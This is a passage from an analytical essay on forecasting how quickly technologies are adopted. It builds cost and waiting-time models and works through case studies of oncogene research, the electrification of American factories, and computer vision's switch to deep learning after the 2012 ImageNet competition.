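2. Once every piece is good enough, somebody combines them into a product that works. Here the objection is that combining the pieces is a separate job, and the cost curves of the parts contain no information about how hard it will be. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, points out that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates. The forecaster may also have left something off the list. Adner and Kapoor, in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, argue that to explain why some technologies quickly replace their rivals and others take decades, one has to look at the whole ecosystem around each technology as well as at the technologies themselves.

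3. Forecasters can date cost parity, the point at which the new technology costs no more than the old one for the same use. One difficulty is that the old technology may improve too. A product that costs four times as much as its rival and gets 10% cheaper every year catches up in 13 years if the rival's cost stays put, but in more than 18 if the rival gets 3% cheaper every year. A deeper difficulty is that parity may be the wrong threshold. The first iPhone cost about $600 when a Nokia phone cost $100, and Seba rightly says that sceptics went wrong by comparing the two as telephones. But if a product can take off at six times the price of the old one, we can't date its takeoff by asking when the prices will be equal. Parity is a better guide when the new product does much the same job as the old one.

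4. Adoption then follows a steep S-curve. According to RethinkX, adoption looks slow until a product has 1 or 2% of the market, after which it speeds up until the product nears 80%. Reaching the threshold of an average user doesn't bring in everyone else, though, and RethinkX's own numbers aren't very steep. RethinkX's *Modelling Disruption* says that growth from 10% to 80% tends to happen within twenty years, and RethinkX's *Predictions* allows 15 years for energy and transport. On a logistic curve, these correspond to about 25 and 18 years from 10% to 90%, and Iowa's farmers took four. Seba also argues that S-curves are getting faster, because the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users and the tablet took two. But a count of users since launch mixes up the start date, the speed and the size of the market.

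5. The incumbent collapses. RethinkX says that an old industry can become unviable when the newcomer has as little as a few percent of the market. This is possible where fixed costs are high. Suppose an industry has revenue of 100, fixed costs of 60 and costs of 35 that vary with output. Its profit is 5, and losing 8% of its sales wipes that out. But an unprofitable industry can close its worst plants and carry on at a smaller size. Seba acknowledges that the web weakened newspapers without destroying them and that ride-hailing had not destroyed taxis, and he counts weakening and transforming an industry as disruption. A forecast of disruption is therefore hard to prove wrong unless it also includes a market share and a date.

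RethinkX also claims that most adoption happens before the steepest point of the curve. The 120 records that Wagenvoort and colleagues compiled show the opposite, with a long, slow approach to the top. If their curve is more accurate, the last users of the old technology will switch later than RethinkX expects.

A dated forecast of collapse needs all five premises to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about a third of the time. The 80% is only illustrative, but a forecast can be unlikely even when each of its premises is plausible. A forecast of only a fast rise, without a date or a collapse, needs fewer premises.

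### Costs that multiply and costs that add

Even if each component gets cheaper on schedule, the effect on the whole system depends on how the costs combine. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real technology.

Costs multiply when each piece reduces the amount needed of the next. Suppose a laboratory's cost per successful result is

C = (price of a machine-hour) × (hours per attempt) × (attempts per success)

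The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so their logarithmic rates of improvement add. The natural logarithm of a cost that falls by 10% a year falls by 0.105 a year (−ln 0.9). If C is the product of three such factors, its logarithm falls by 0.316 a year, so C itself falls by 27% a year.

To convert this into adoption, suppose that the logarithms of users' thresholds follow a bell curve, much as in Davies's version of the threshold account, with a standard deviation of σ. The middle 80% of a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide. Going from 10% to 90% adoption therefore takes

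T = 2.56σ / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

years, where each r is the yearly fall in the logarithm of one factor. If σ is one log unit, C has to fall by a factor of 13 to carry adoption from 10% to 90%.

| Spread of users' thresholds (σ) | One factor falling 10% a year | Three factors falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 log unit | 24 years | 8 years |
| 0.3 log units | 7 years | 2.4 years |

The best case for the convergence argument is that three unremarkable trends together produce a rapid switch. Combining trends also makes the start date easier to predict. If a forecaster misjudges the typical user's threshold by a factor of two, the predicted date is off by almost seven years with one trend and by about two years with three. But one trend produces an equally rapid switch if users are alike, as Iowa's corn farmers were.

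Many costs add rather than multiply, such as those of a phone's parts, or of a solar panel and its battery. The total falls at the average of the rates at which its parts fall, weighted by their share of the total. If three components each get 10% cheaper a year, so does the product. Convergence then doesn't speed up adoption, which takes 24 years with either one component or three when σ is one log unit.

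If the components improve at different rates, the total cost depends more and more on the slowest one. For example, a product might cost 100, with 90 spent on components that get 20% cheaper every year and 10 on one that gets 2% cheaper.

| Year | Fast components | Slow component | Total cost | Forecast from the first year's 18% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 13.4 |
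| 20 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 0.04 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

If users will adopt the product once its cost falls to 5, a forecaster who extends the first year's trend will expect adoption in year 15, but it will happen in year 35. The component that causes the delay was only a tenth of the original cost, so it would have been easy to leave out of the analysis. If its cost didn't fall at all, the total would never drop below 10.

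McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, studied a richer version in which total cost is the sum of the component costs and the components depend on one another. At each step of their model, an engineer picks a component at random and tries new versions of it and of the other components it affects, which makes d components in all. The engineer keeps the change only if the combined cost of those d components falls. Total cost then falls as a power of the number of attempts:

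C ∝ (attempts)^(−1/(γd))

γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure for real products. Improvement is slower when the components depend more on one another.

In the model by McNerney and colleagues, the number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate of improvement, so a product doesn't improve faster merely because it has many improving parts. When some components are harder to improve than others, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. Progress can then stall for long periods, with an occasional large drop in cost when somebody improves the bottleneck. A drop like that could set off a sudden shift in adoption, but its timing in the model is random. McNerney and colleagues checked their formula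 against simulations, so it describes how such a design would behave if engineers searched by trial and error.

### Waiting for the last piece

Some pieces, such as a theory, an algorithm or a working procedure, have no cost curve to extend before they exist. A random wait is a better model for these. Suppose that a new way of working needs three such pieces, which arrive independently of one another. Each takes 10 years on average and has the same chance of arriving in any year, however long the wait has already been.

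With three pieces outstanding, the first arrives after 10/3 years on average. Two are then outstanding, and the next takes another 10/2 years. The last takes another 10. The total is

10 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 18 years

Each piece has a probability of 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of arriving within 10 years, so the probability that all three do is 0.63³, or 25%. A forecaster who expects the whole thing in about ten years because each piece is about ten years away will be disappointed three times out of four. The probability falls further as more pieces are needed.

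| Pieces needed | Average wait for the last | Chance of having all within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 63% |
| 3 | 18 years | 25% |
| 5 | 23 years | 10% |
| 8 | 27 years | 3% |

The wait also varies widely. With three pieces, it has a one in ten chance of being under 6 years and a one in ten chance of being over 33. Progress on the other pieces doesn't narrow this range much. When two of the three have arrived, the remaining wait still averages 10 years, though people may feel that the new method is nearly here.

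The waits for different pieces are probably not independent, so in some cases the model overestimates how long it takes to get them all. Kodama reports a survey in which Japanese industrial scientists and engineers named the fields outside their own where they most hoped for advances. Of those outside electronics, 72% named electronics for the next five years. If several pieces depend on better electronics, they will tend to arrive together. In the extreme case where one advance delivers all three pieces, the average wait is 10 years and the chance of having them within 10 years is 63%. Researchers also have more reason to work on a piece once it is the only one missing.

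Waiting can also make the eventual shift sudden. Suppose that two factors in the cost of a method each fall by 10% a year, that a third necessary piece doesn't exist yet, and that users' thresholds have a spread of one log unit. If the missing piece arrives ten years after the method would otherwise have become worth using for a tenth of the field, the cost has fallen by 2.1 log units in the meantime, and the method is worth using for about 80% of the field on the first day. Adoption is then limited only by how fast people can hear about the method, learn it and obtain the equipment. This version of the argument explains a long delay followed by a sudden rise better than the others do, but the date of the shift depends on the missing piece, which has no trend.

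### Why a specialised field might move faster or slower

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura described how quickly cancer research took up the study of oncogenes, genes that can turn a normal cell cancerous. The US National Institutes of Health spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 projects in 1987.

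Fujimura attributes the speed to a "standardized package" of a theory and a set of tools. According to the theory, various kinds of cancer come from changes in normal genes, so researchers knew what to look for. They could then study those genes with the tools of recombinant DNA, which let biologists cut, join and copy genes. A laboratory that adopted both could plan a project with a good chance of producing a publishable result quickly, which Fujimura calls a doable problem. One researcher described the work as a sequence of obvious steps: identify the protein, clone the gene, sequence the gene.

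A technique is ready to contribute to a sudden shift when outsiders can use it, which may be years after it first works. Biologists first joined the DNA of a bacterium to that of a higher organism in the early 1970s, and by 1977 they had good methods for cloning and sequencing, but Fujimura says that outsiders still couldn't use them efficiently. By about 1980 specialists had turned the methods into routine procedures, and a standard manual followed in 1982. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order, and a non-profit collection distributed oncogene samples for little more than the cost of shipping. The boom came after this work, so a forecaster who took the first successful experiment as the date of readiness would have been several years early. The other half of the package was a theory, so the forecaster could not have used cost curves to date it.

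On the threshold account, standardisation makes switching easier and makes its difficulty more similar across laboratories, so more of them switch at the same time. Shared standards of success have a similar effect. Cancer researchers depended on the same funders and journals, and a graduate student told Fujimura about moving from immunology to oncogenes because a professor had advised that the money was there. Fujimura writes that by 1984 people were joining mainly because others had, as the contagion account describes.

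The growth in oncogene projects probably exaggerates the speed of the shift. The National Institutes of Health created its oncogene category only in 1983, and the director of its cancer institute told Fujimura that he talked to Congress about oncogenes because nobody there understood "molecular genetics". A popular word attracts projects that would have existed anyway. The number of oncogene projects rose about twelvefold in four years, but spending on the broader category of genetic manipulation in cancer research took ten years to rise by as much. Neither figure is a share of the field, so we can't calculate how long adoption took to go from 10% to 90%. The older approaches didn't collapse, since chemotherapy research lost about 30% of its funding at the institute over six years and research without molecular methods continued. Fujimura studied one success, mostly through interviews and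 observation, and leaves open whether such packages matter as much elsewhere.

Specialised fields also have obstacles that consumer markets lack, one of which is training. If every user of a difficult technique can teach one newcomer a year, the number of users at first doubles every year. On a logistic curve, adoption then takes about 6 years to go from 10% to 90%, however good the technique is. If teaching a newcomer takes two years, it takes about 13. Fujimura gives the example of separating DNA fragments in a centrifuge. This required "golden hands", and few researchers attempted it until a simpler method and equipment for it came onto the market.

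Supply can be a tighter limit. If 400 laboratories want an instrument and the only manufacturer makes 20 a year, going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 16 years. A small field may also struggle to attract suppliers because they prefer larger markets, which is why Griliches thought seed companies went first to the states with the most corn. If regulators require a single approval for the whole field, adoption starts later but is no slower once it begins, and may even be faster if demand builds up in the meantime. Requiring each site to get its own approval slows adoption itself.

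The National Research Council distinguishes technologies that people can copy with little investment, such as a new search algorithm, from those that need expensive infrastructure, such as semiconductor manufacturing. A field whose new method is a program can adopt it without waiting for equipment, though its members still have to learn the method and decide whether to trust its results.

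## Electric motors in factories, 1880s to 1920s

By 1895 an American manufacturer could buy a reliable electric motor, run it on power from a distant generating station, and read engineers' arguments for fitting a motor to every machine. But in 1899 motors supplied only 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share didn't pass half until the end of the First World War. Productivity hardly grew in the 1910s and then surged in the 1920s.

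The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Economists were then puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from engineers' papers and trade journals of the period. In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and this took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

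Manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the existing shafts. One motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Manufacturers probably began using motors in 1883, and Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable ones above one horsepower in 1885. The switch saved money mainly for small users. According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while an engine of 500 horsepower or more could run on 1.5. A motor's efficiency hardly depended on its size. Small workshops therefore reached the threshold for adoption first, whereas large farms had done so with the reaper.

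In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and a short shaft. By 1892 General Electric had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting at its works in Schenectady, New York. A factory with group drive could shut down one department while the others ran, and it typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

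The next step, unit drive, put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while a group motor had to meet only the average demand plus a margin. Unit drive also usually cost more to install, but it let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and add a machine without rehanging shafts.

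In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20%, 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from satisfied customers, so they probably exaggerate the typical gain, but they suggest that a forecaster waiting for electric power to become cheaper than steam power would have been tracking the wrong cost. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said the company would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

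The last step was to design the building around the work. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that walls could be lighter once they no longer had to support heavy shafting. Firms could spread production over a single storey and move materials in a line from one machine to the next. They had the money to build such plants in the 1920s, when investment was high.

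The pieces became available over about forty years.

| Piece | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Reliable motors above one horsepower | 1885 |
| Alternating-current motors, which were cheaper and didn't spark | 1892 |
| Power transmitted from a distant station | 1891 to 1895 |
| Large-scale group drive | By 1892 |
| Machine tools built to take a motor | Some models by 1904, still only a trend in 1928 |
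| Cheap power from utilities | After about 1914 |
| Single-storey plants designed for unit drive | Mostly the 1920s |

A forecaster could have plotted the prices of motors and power, but there was no such curve for redesigned tools and buildings, which were like the missing pieces in the waiting-time model. At least one engineer, F. B. Duncan, identified a bottleneck in 1904, when he argued that electric operation would make no permanent advance until manufacturers designed the motor and the tool for each other.

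### The electric share of factory power

Devine's 1982 report gives the horsepower installed to drive factory machinery in the United States, from which we can calculate shares.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% |
| 1939 | 86% | 8% |

The figures combine all three kinds of electric drive, and unit drive inflates them. Suppose an industry has 100 horsepower of steam and 100 of electric group drive. If the electric half changes to unit drive with five times the motor capacity, the electric share rises from 50% to 83%, even if no factory retires a steam engine.

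We can roughly correct for this. Factories had about the same horsepower per unit of capital in 1919 as in 1889. If they had needed as much horsepower per unit of capital in 1929 as in 1899, the remaining steam engines, water wheels and other direct drives would have run about 28% of the machinery. Electricity's share would then have been 72% instead of 78%, so the distortion seems modest.

### The surge of the 1920s and David's reasons for the delay

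Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew in American manufacturing by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919, by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, and by a little under 2% a year from then until 1937. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. David proposed electrification as the cause, and gave three main reasons why its benefits came so late.

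The first reason factories were slow to switch to electricity is that old plants were still profitable. Suppose an old steam-driven plant can make a product for 90 in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric plant would need only 75 for these, but another 20 to pay for the building and machines, for a total of 95. The owner is better off keeping the old plant, although someone building a new factory might well choose electricity.

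Waiting for old steam engines to wear out can't fully explain why factories were slow to switch to electric motors before 1909, because many manufacturers were still buying new steam engines. Between 1899 and 1909 they added about 4 million horsepower of steam engines to drive machinery directly, almost as much as they added in electric motors. In the following decade steam capacity fell slightly and motors supplied all the growth. Factories then cut their steam-engine capacity by 40% in the 1920s.

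The second reason, that cheap utility power came late, better explains those purchases. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The real price therefore fell by about four fifths between 1902 and 1920, whereas a forecaster extending the trend of the 1890s would have expected a fall of about one fifth.

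The price of electricity fell faster partly because utilities adopted the steam turbine, which became cheaper per unit of power as it got larger. State regulation also helped by freeing utilities from most control by individual towns, which made it easier for them to attract investment and build regional networks. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, and generated the rest themselves.

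The third reason is that factory design and skills had to change. Devine notes that converting to unit drive didn't raise productivity automatically. In 1905 Detroit Edison was offering to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. David and Wright add that firms had to rethink how they divided up tasks, and that reliable long-term workers became more valuable because electrified plants were easy to disrupt.

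David also argued that the largest effect on productivity growth should come after the halfway point of adoption. In its simplest form, suppose that a factory saves a fraction s of its costs by switching, and that a share P of factories has switched. The average cost is then 1 − sP of the original, and productivity grows at the rate

g = s · (dP/dt) / (1 − sP)

g peaks slightly after the midpoint of adoption because its denominator is still shrinking when the logistic curve is steepest. If the switch yields 30% more output from the same inputs, s is 0.23 and g peaks at 53% adoption, the level American manufacturing had reached in 1919.

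The formula explains the timing of the surge better than its size. Given how fast motors actually spread, g would peak at only about 1.1% a year. Even if every factory had gained 30% within the 1920s, productivity would have grown by about 2.7% a year, half the actual rate. David's 1990 paper attributes about half of the acceleration to the growth in motor capacity. That share looks close to the upper limit, unless electrification brought larger gains in the 1920s than those Crocker collected.

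David and Wright see a second cause in the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had exceeded a million people a year before 1914. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright call the surge a confluence of these two largely independent developments. If they are right, the surge depended partly on immigration law, which hardly anybody forecasting the future of electric motors would have considered.

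### What later studies support

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, tested the story with data on American industries in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Hydroelectric stations produced cheap power that utilities could not yet send far, so factories within about 70 kilometres of one had an advantage. The researchers measured whether the productivity gap between industries with high and low power use per unit of output in 1890 changed more in counties near a station.

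By 1900, output per worker near power stations had grown about 4% more in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th, over and above any such difference elsewhere. This advantage grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When the researchers ignored location and compared industries across the country, the gains appeared only in 1930, which reproduces the long delay in David's account. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power rather than the need to reorganise. Factories near the stations did reorganise, but within about ten years, using more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations.

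This supports David's second reason for slow adoption and counts against the third. The result for 1900 is less secure than the later ones because it relies on a map of the stations that existed in 1912. Estimates based on a list of stations from 1900 were much noisier, though they still showed gains by 1920. The study measures output per worker, part of which came from extra capital, so its figures aren't directly comparable with David's. Its method removes any change that affected a whole industry or a whole county, so it can't be used to identify the cause of a nationwide surge in the 1920s.

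Individual factories also seem to have benefited. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) collected data on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

Comparisons between countries support David's first two reasons. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had roughly caught up with American ones in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s. Japan had mechanised less of its industry before motors arrived, so it had fewer steam-driven plants to replace, and by 1930 its shift to electric power was more complete than America's. David and Wright point out that both countries could also copy methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error.

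*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2020), by Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer, gives evidence from an older technology, mechanised cotton spinning in France, that reorganisation can take decades. Mechanisation moved spinning from homes into factories, which owners had to learn how to lay out and run. Around 1800 the mills varied widely in productivity, and many were very inefficient. By the 1840s the worst had disappeared, and this accounted for most of the industry's productivity growth. Papermaking and metalworking, which had long used large workplaces, didn't follow this pattern.

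The French mills had already bought their machines, so their history supports David's third reason as an explanation for late productivity gains but offers little evidence about why adoption was late. The French history is also compatible with the quick gains near American power stations, because manufacturers in 1900 already knew how to run a factory and had less to learn than French mill owners a century earlier.

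### Start date, speed and ceiling

The electric share reached 86% in 1939 and was over 85% in the early 1980s, according to Devine's 1982 report, so 86% is a reasonable ceiling. Interpolating between census years on a logistic curve puts the share at 10% of that ceiling in about 1902 and 90% in about 1928. The growth rate was about 0.17 a year, and the shift took about 26 years, compared with about four for hybrid corn in Iowa.

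The shift to electric power as a whole was therefore gradual. About 30 years passed between Sprague's motors and cheap utility power, and adoption took almost as long. In the 1920s, productivity growth changed suddenly, but the electric share rose by 25 percentage points, slightly less than the 28 points of the decade before.

Unit drive may have spread more abruptly, but nobody counted the machines that had their own motors. From textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools, Devine infers that it became the most common way to drive machinery during the late 1910s and the 1920s. That might mean it rose from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 15 years, after a delay of about 30 years. This would be closer to a sudden shift.

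By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that it would "soon be adopted for even very small machines". In 1926, however, an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses. Unit drive did spread as Dunn predicted, but about 20 years later than he expected.

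## Image recognition after 2012

American factories took about 26 years to switch to electric power, but researchers in computer vision, who write programs that identify what is in an image, changed their main method within about two years of a competition in 2012. Before then, most of them decided by hand which edges, textures and colours a program should pick out, and the program learned from examples only how to turn these features into a label such as "leopard". After 2012 most of them trained deep neural networks, which learn all the steps from labelled images.

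### The pieces and their dates

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as saying that three elements of modern AI came together for the first time in 2012: neural networks, large collections of data, and computing on graphics processors. People in separate fields had developed each one, mostly without the others in mind.

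A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Training means finding weights that give the right answers, and backpropagation is a method for doing this. It calculates how the error would change if each weight in the final layer changed slightly, then uses the chain rule of calculus to do the same for each earlier layer in turn. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next examples.

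Several people worked out this method independently from the 1960s on, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun was using it to train convolutional networks. In these, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch, so there are far fewer weights to learn. By the mid-1990s banks were reading cheques with LeCun's networks. But the networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and by 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, classifiers with a more elegant mathematical theory.

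Graphics processors (GPUs) are chips for video games, with hundreds of small processors that draw different parts of the screen at the same time. In late 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use its GPUs for other calculations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. Training a neural network also happens to suit GPUs, because it consists mostly of multiplications that the small processors can do at the same time.

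Li began building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at Princeton in 2007. Her previous collection had 9,000 images, and ImageNet ended up with 14 million in nearly 22,000 categories. She and a graduate student calculated that labelling them with undergraduates' help would take more than 18 years. The work took two years on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay.

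| Piece | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1960s, but widely known only from 1986 |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| GPUs that programmers could use for general calculations | Late 2006 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| Units that train faster, and a method against memorising | 2010 and 2012 |

Li's list leaves out the last row, but the winners of the 2012 competition relied on it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) write in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using traditional units. In a test on a smaller collection of images, a network with the newer units reached the same training error six times faster than one with traditional units. Dropout, the method against memorising, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training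 step.

The data and the chips were useful mainly in combination. A large network can memorise a small collection of images and then fail on new ones. The winning network had 60 million weights, and even 1.2 million photographs were too few to prevent this, so the team also used dropout and trained on cropped and mirrored copies. But a larger collection takes longer to train on. Training went through the photographs about 90 times and took five to six days on two gaming cards. On chips a hundredth as fast, it would have taken about a year and a half. If the newer units also made the full network six times faster to train, the old ones would have needed about a month on the same cards. The savings from the chips and the units multiply, as in the best case for the convergence argument.

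### The competition

In 2010 Li's team turned part of ImageNet into an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules and the entries. Each team could train its program on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The program then had to label new photographs, with five guesses for each. The main score, the top-5 error, is the percentage of photographs for which none of the five guesses was right. One aim listed on the organisers' slides for 2012 was to let promising techniques emerge through competition.

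| Year | Teams | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Teams using deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 33.6% | None |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 31.0% | None |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 26.2% | One |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | 13.0% | The vast majority |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | 7.3% | Almost all |

The 2012 winner, now called AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, was a convolutional network with eight layers. LeCun had described a similar network in 1998, with seven layers and a thousandth as many weights. AlexNet's 16.4% error came from averaging five networks, and one network alone had an error of 18.2%. The team also entered a version trained on extra ImageNet photographs, which lowered the error to 15.3%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, and two other teams within a percentage point of it all used hand-designed features, which suggests that the old approach was running out of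 easy gains.

By 2015, the error rate of the best networks had fallen by another factor of three, to about that of the better of two human annotators. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives that annotator's error rate as 5.1%. Later networks made fewer mistakes than that. The ImageNet competition ended in 2017, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

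Russakovsky and colleagues don't give exact counts of deep networks for 2013 and 2014, but the scores support their phrase "the vast majority". Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task in 2013, 16 did better than the runner-up of 2012, and nine did better than AlexNet. If "the vast majority" means about 80%, a logistic curve through one sixth in 2012 and 80% in 2013 has a growth rate of about 3 a year, and goes from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half. Iowa's corn farmers, a fast case, took four years. The shift was sudden compared with the more than two decades that its main pieces had taken to mature.

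The competition results probably exaggerate how fast the whole field moved. More teams entered in 2013 than in the previous three years combined, so many of the new users of deep networks were new entrants rather than converts from other methods. A group without a deep network also had little reason to enter a contest it would probably lose. But some groups did convert. Oxford's team had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with hand-designed features, and two years later it came second with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that computer vision researchers switched "over the next year or two". *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift in machine learning as a whole. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning that year.

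Switching was also cheap. A laboratory needed only a couple of gaming cards, and the winners had published their code. In 2014 several teams built on Caffe, an open-source program for training such networks. Caffe helped the method spread, much as standardised packages had helped spread oncogene research.

### How big was the jump?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It counts a jump as large if a single step brings at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (AI Impacts, 2020) applies this test to the competition. The group extended the trend in the best error rates from 2010 and 2011 and calculated how many years ahead of it AlexNet was. Two years of data can't show whether a trend is straight or curved, so the group repeated the calculation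 with the logarithm of the error rate and again with its reciprocal.

| Measure | Change from 2010 to 2011 | Change from 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 |

The error rate, for example, fell about four times as much in 2012 as it had the year before. One year of progress was expected anyway, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend on this measure. AI Impacts considers the other two measures more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% should be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. On all three measures, AlexNet was well short of the ten-year threshold.

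This conclusion depends heavily on the improvement between 2010 and 2011. If the 2011 winner had had an error of 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the reciprocal measure would put AlexNet 14 years ahead, and an error of 24.6% would put it three years ahead. The organisers also changed the categories between 2010 and 2012, though this seems to have mattered little. On the 2010 photographs, AlexNet had an error of 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published between the two.

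A test for one-off jumps also does not detect a change in the rate of progress. The lowest error rate fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014. AlexNet began a steeper trend, which may have mattered more to researchers choosing a method than the size of the 2012 improvement.

A performance jump equal to three to six years of progress can coincide with an almost complete switch in adoption, because competitors choose the method with the lowest error. Suppose an old method's error is stuck at 26%, while a new method's error falls from 34% to 28%, 22% and 16% in successive years. The lowest available error is then 26%, 26%, 22% and 16%. It never falls by more than six points in a year, yet in the third year every competitor has a reason to switch. We don't know whether neural networks improved this smoothly, because nobody entered one in 2010 or 2011.

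The shared benchmark made it obvious which method was ahead. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks it took striking results on a test that people broadly understood to start changing minds, and that without such tests the change might have taken many more years.

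*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that rival approaches, including support vector machines, faded so quickly around 2014 partly because benchmarks reward accuracy above everything else. This favours deep networks, because researchers can reliably make them more accurate by making them bigger. If Koch and Peterson are right, deep learning's ceiling was so high partly because of how the field measured success.

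### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the delay in recognising the value of deep neural networks. An ordinary processor can carry out almost any set of instructions, but it works through them one at a time and fetches its data through a single channel. Training a deep network means multiplying large matrices, which needs data faster than that channel can supply it. Hinton and others had argued in the early 1980s that neural networks would need hardware that performs many operations at once.

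Engineers built specialised computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited programs that reason with logical rules, the dominant approach to AI at the time. The few chips for neural networks had no consumer market to fund them, and even today a new chip generation typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Demand for video games eventually funded suitable chips, which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke". She notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Most university laboratories could have afforded the later system, but few could have afforded the earlier one. In terms of the threshold account, GPUs brought the cost within reach of nearly the whole field at once.

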